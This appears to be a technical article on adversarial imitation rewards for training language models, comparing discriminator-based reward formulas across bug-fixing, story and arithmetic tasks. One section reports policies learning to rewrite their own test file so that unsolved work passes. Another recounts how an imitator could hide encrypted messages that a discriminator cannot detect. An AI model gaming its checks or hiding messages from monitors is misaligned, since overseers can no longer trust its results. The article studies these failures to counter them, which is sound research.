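Write h for the probability that a person gives an output and q for the probability that the policy does. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of each, its best possible estimate is

D = h / (h + q).

At the junction where 60% of drivers go straight on and 40% turn, a policy that always goes straight on gets a reward of 0.6/(0.6 + 1) = 0.375 from the judge. Turning, which the policy never does, would get nearly 1. Once the policy matches the human rates, both choices get 0.5, so the reward no longer favours either. A likelihood reward would favour going straight on whatever the policy did.

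Averaged over the policy's outputs, the reward is

E[D] = ½ − ¼ · Σ (h − q)² / (h + q).

The sum is a distance measure called the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. It is zero only when the policy matches people exactly, so the average reward is highest there, at 0.5. The reward therefore needs no separate entropy bonus.

Multiplying the judge's score by the correctness check changes this somewhat. Damani and colleagues say the product puts correctness first, but a higher pass rate can make up for a lower judge score, and vice versa. A policy that matches people and passes 60% of the time averages 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A policy that always gives one answer, as in the junction example, averages the same if it passes 80% of the time.

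### Four ways to turn the discriminator's output into a reward

An appendix to the VARL paper compares four reward formulas and rejects three on mathematical grounds. It reports no training runs with the rejected formulas. A table shows each formula applied to a policy that goes straight 99.9% of the time and turns 0.1% of the time.

| Reward | Going straight on | Turning |
|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)) | −0.51 | 5.99 |
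| log(1 + D/(1 − D)) | 0.47 | 5.99 |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.77 | 20.0 |
| D | 0.375 | 0.998 |

With an ideal discriminator, log(D/(1 − D)) equals log h − log q, which is a likelihood reward plus an entropy bonus of weight one. Its average over the policy's outputs is minus the KL divergence from the policy to the human distribution, the objective that earlier sections recommended. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that a discriminator trained to compare pairs of responses also learns log h − log q, up to a constant for each prompt.

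Multiplying this formula by the check causes a problem, because a passing response can then earn −0.51 while a failing one earns zero, so the policy gets a higher reward by failing. The next two formulas are never negative, but they have no upper limit, so a few very rare outputs could dominate an update. Only D itself stays between 0 and 1.

### Bug fixes that stay small

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 faulty Python programs from coding contests, each with a human fix, and tested it on 500 more. VARL raised the share of programs fixed from 50% to 65%. The VARL-trained model's edits were about as large as people's, measured in tokens inserted or deleted.

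Training on the check alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. Ordinary fine-tuning on the human fixes produced small edits but little improvement in accuracy.

In one of the paper's examples, a program has two mistakes. It sorts a list in a way that leaves the variable empty, and it uses the wrong symbol for a power. The fine-tuned model corrects only the symbol. The model trained on the check alone replaces the program with a different one, which also fails. VARL corrects both mistakes and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

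### Stories with a more human mix of tones

Stories can't be checked for correctness, so a language model judge replaced the checker. The judge compared each of the policy's stories with a human story written for the same prompt, and passed those it preferred to the human version. The human stories were well-liked responses to writing prompts on Reddit. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was the judge during training, and GPT-5.5 was the judge in the final test.

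VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone did slightly better, but produced less varied stories. To compare the methods, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. The labels for VARL's stories had higher entropy, and their frequencies were closer to those of human stories.

More than half of the stories from the policy trained on the verdict alone had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. An ideal discriminator that saw only tone would score ominous stories at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and other stories at about 0.64. The policy would then lose most of its reward on every ominous story because it overuses that tone.

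### A test that the model can rewrite

The third task, Countdown-Code, has a deliberately flawed checker. The model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and it returns one file with its solution and another with the test, so it can pass by changing the test. The demonstrations came from another AI model, o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated this way.

VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when the model was trained with a checker it couldn't alter. When trained on the flawed check alone, the model learned to edit the test instead of doing the arithmetic. VARL's policy also began to cheat at around step 30, but its cheating rate soon fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as a sign that the policy had produced the output.

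The theory of an ideal discriminator doesn't fully explain this result. In the final comparison, VARL cheated in 1% of its outputs, or about 1.6% of those that passed. With cheating in 10% of the demonstrations, an ideal discriminator would score a cheating response at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.016), or 0.86, and an honest one at 0.48. That should push cheating back up towards 10%. Perhaps the policy's way of cheating looked different from o4-mini's, or the discriminator still had examples from the early burst of cheating in its training data. The low rate may depend on details of the training that another task wouldn't share.

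A KL penalty towards the fine-tuned starting model did not help, as the cheating rate stayed above 96% with weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. Damani and colleagues attribute this to KL comparing models token by token, but the small weights are a simpler explanation. If the starting model cheated once in 100 outputs, a policy that always cheated could have a divergence of only 4.6 nats. At the largest weight, that is a penalty of 0.046, compared with a reward of 1 for passing the test.

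In the experiments, adding the two rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for bug fixes but much worse on Countdown-Code. Suppose an honest attempt passes 20% of the time and earns 0.5 from the discriminator, while a cheating attempt always passes but earns almost nothing from the discriminator. Adding the rewards favours cheating, with about 1 against 0.7 for honesty, whereas multiplying them favours honesty, with 0.1 against almost zero for cheating.

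### Unsolved Sudokus and hidden messages

Damani and colleagues also trained policies on the discriminator's output alone. These policies made small bug fixes, wrote stories with a human-like mix of features and rarely cheated. But accuracy on bug fixing did not improve, because the discriminator had learned what human fixes look like but not whether they work. Accuracy on Countdown-Code did not improve meaningfully either, and the story win rate rose only slightly.

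This bears on an older comparison from AI alignment. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* sets adversarial imitation, where the imitator's score comes from fooling a discriminator, against imitation by likelihood, where the score is the log-probability that the imitator gives to a person's actual answer. (The latter is ordinary maximum likelihood training, not a likelihood reward.)

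Suppose people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't. A discriminator can detect the failure by checking the grid. A log-probability is harder to interpret, because a score of −50 nats might be excellent if people's answers vary a lot and terrible if they don't, and nobody knows in advance how much they vary. Arbital adds that adversarial training rewards any efficient way of imitating a person, while there may be no efficient way to build a model that provably gives the person's answers high probability.

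The Sudoku argument depends on a discriminator that can check the imitator's output. Taylor and colleagues (2016) warned that if the discriminator can judge grammar but not content, the imitator will learn only to be grammatical. The discriminator-only results look much like the failure they described.

A more capable discriminator can do better. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used one that writes out its reasoning before deciding and is shown an expert's answer alongside the policy's. Without any checker, their policies beat the best comparable methods by 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle like Countdown and by 8.2 on mathematics.

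Arbital's objection to adversarial imitation is that some differences from human behaviour are too hard to detect. An imitator might draw cats as people do but hide messages in the pictures. Taylor and colleagues describe a version in which the imitator encrypts the message and puts it in the image's least significant bits, which would otherwise be random. Even a discriminator more intelligent than the imitator has no effective way to find the message without the key.

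Likelihood training avoids this, because an imitator that drew only pictures with messages would give almost no probability to the pictures people actually draw. A likelihood reward would not avoid it if the bits that carry the message are random in human pictures, since every pattern of those bits is then equally probable and a picture with a message scores the same as one without. An exact entropy bonus would penalize the loss of randomness, falling by about 69 nats for a fixed 100-bit message.

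### Keeping the discriminator useful

Any single version of the discriminator is a fixed reward, and a policy can exploit it. At the junction, the discriminator trained on a policy that always goes straight gives the highest reward for turning. If the policy then always turns, the next discriminator gives turning 0.29 and going straight nearly 1, which pushes the policy back towards going straight.

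Damani and colleagues took several precautions against this:

- They trained the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps.
- They drew half of the policy's examples from recent outputs and half from a random store of all its earlier passing outputs.
- They stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs reached 80%, so that it didn't get too far ahead of the policy.

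The stored outputs reduce the swings. If they contain equal numbers of drivers going straight on and turning, the ideal reward is 0.55 for going straight on and only slightly less, 0.44, for turning. Damani and colleagues still list instability among the method's main limitations, and say their engineering work reduced it but did not eliminate it.

Related work on chatbots shows that updating the discriminator during training can prevent the model from exploiting the reward. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning, but with a frozen discriminator the model was exploiting the reward after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

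Continuing to train the discriminator can cause problems of its own. In one run of the same method, Ma and colleagues found that the discriminator's accuracy on new outputs fell below chance six times. When they replaced half of each training batch with stored comparisons, accuracy fell below chance once. Cai and colleagues found that as their policy improved, a discriminator that saw one answer at a time could only guess, and its rewards became mostly noise. They had it compare two answers instead and allowed it to declare a tie.

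### Choosing the features, and judging the stories

When the discriminator read whole stories instead of descriptions of them, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories swung between long and short, and the policy received less reward from the discriminator. Using descriptions removed that shortcut. Stories with the same description also get the same reward, so an idea isn't penalised for having many possible wordings, as it is under likelihood.

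But the discriminator can't correct anything that the description leaves out. If the descriptions never mention opening sentences, a policy could begin every story with the same one without being penalized. Someone has to decide which properties matter, as Rita and colleagues did with the length of summaries. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) makes this choice explicit by limiting the discriminator to a few named properties, so that developers can inspect what it rewards.

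The story results also depend on AI judges throughout. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged the stories in training and wrote the descriptions, which include its opinions of the stories' quality. GPT-5.5 supplied the final win rates and the labels used to measure diversity. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) cites evidence that general-purpose models can be unreliable and biased judges of creative writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that such judges systematically underrate expert human writing relative to fluent AI prose.

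A bias of that kind would inflate the 22% win rate, though GPT-5.5 still preferred the human story 78% of the time. The bug-fixing results are more reliable because they rest on tests and counts of changed tokens. Ye and colleagues did ask people to compare answers, and their adversarially trained models won more than half the time in almost all the comparisons with the original and fine-tuned models. However, those models were imitating another AI.

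### Why adversarial training did worse for VIPER

VIPER's likelihood reward outperformed an adversarial method, which seems to conflict with VARL's success. Escontrela and colleagues stopped the adversarial runs on the simulated walking and balancing tasks early because the results were so poor. The method did much worse when it learned from videos of all the tasks at once than from videos of one task. The researchers suspect that the discriminator came to label every frame of the agent's current task as fake, which left the agent with no guidance.

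The starting points probably explain much of the difference. VIPER's agents learned from scratch, and a discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent from an expert. If it scores everything the agent does near zero, small improvements barely raise the reward. VARL's policies were already competent language models, and the researchers held the discriminator back when it became too accurate. VARL also had a checker to cover the part of the task its discriminator failed to learn, while the adversarial agents had no task reward.

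A discriminator can also fail without being too strong. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a physical table game, a discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time. Its scores perfectly ranked situations by how close the player's peg was to the ball, which is useful information, but they differed so little that the agent trained on them played poorly.

These experiments don't show whether a discriminator is generally better than likelihood. Escontrela and colleagues tested the adversarial method as a competitor to their own. Jaegle and colleagues found that a strong adversarial method performed about as well as their likelihood ratio on similar tasks. Damani and colleagues compared VARL with fine-tuning, the check alone and KL penalties, but not with a likelihood reward multiplied by the same check.
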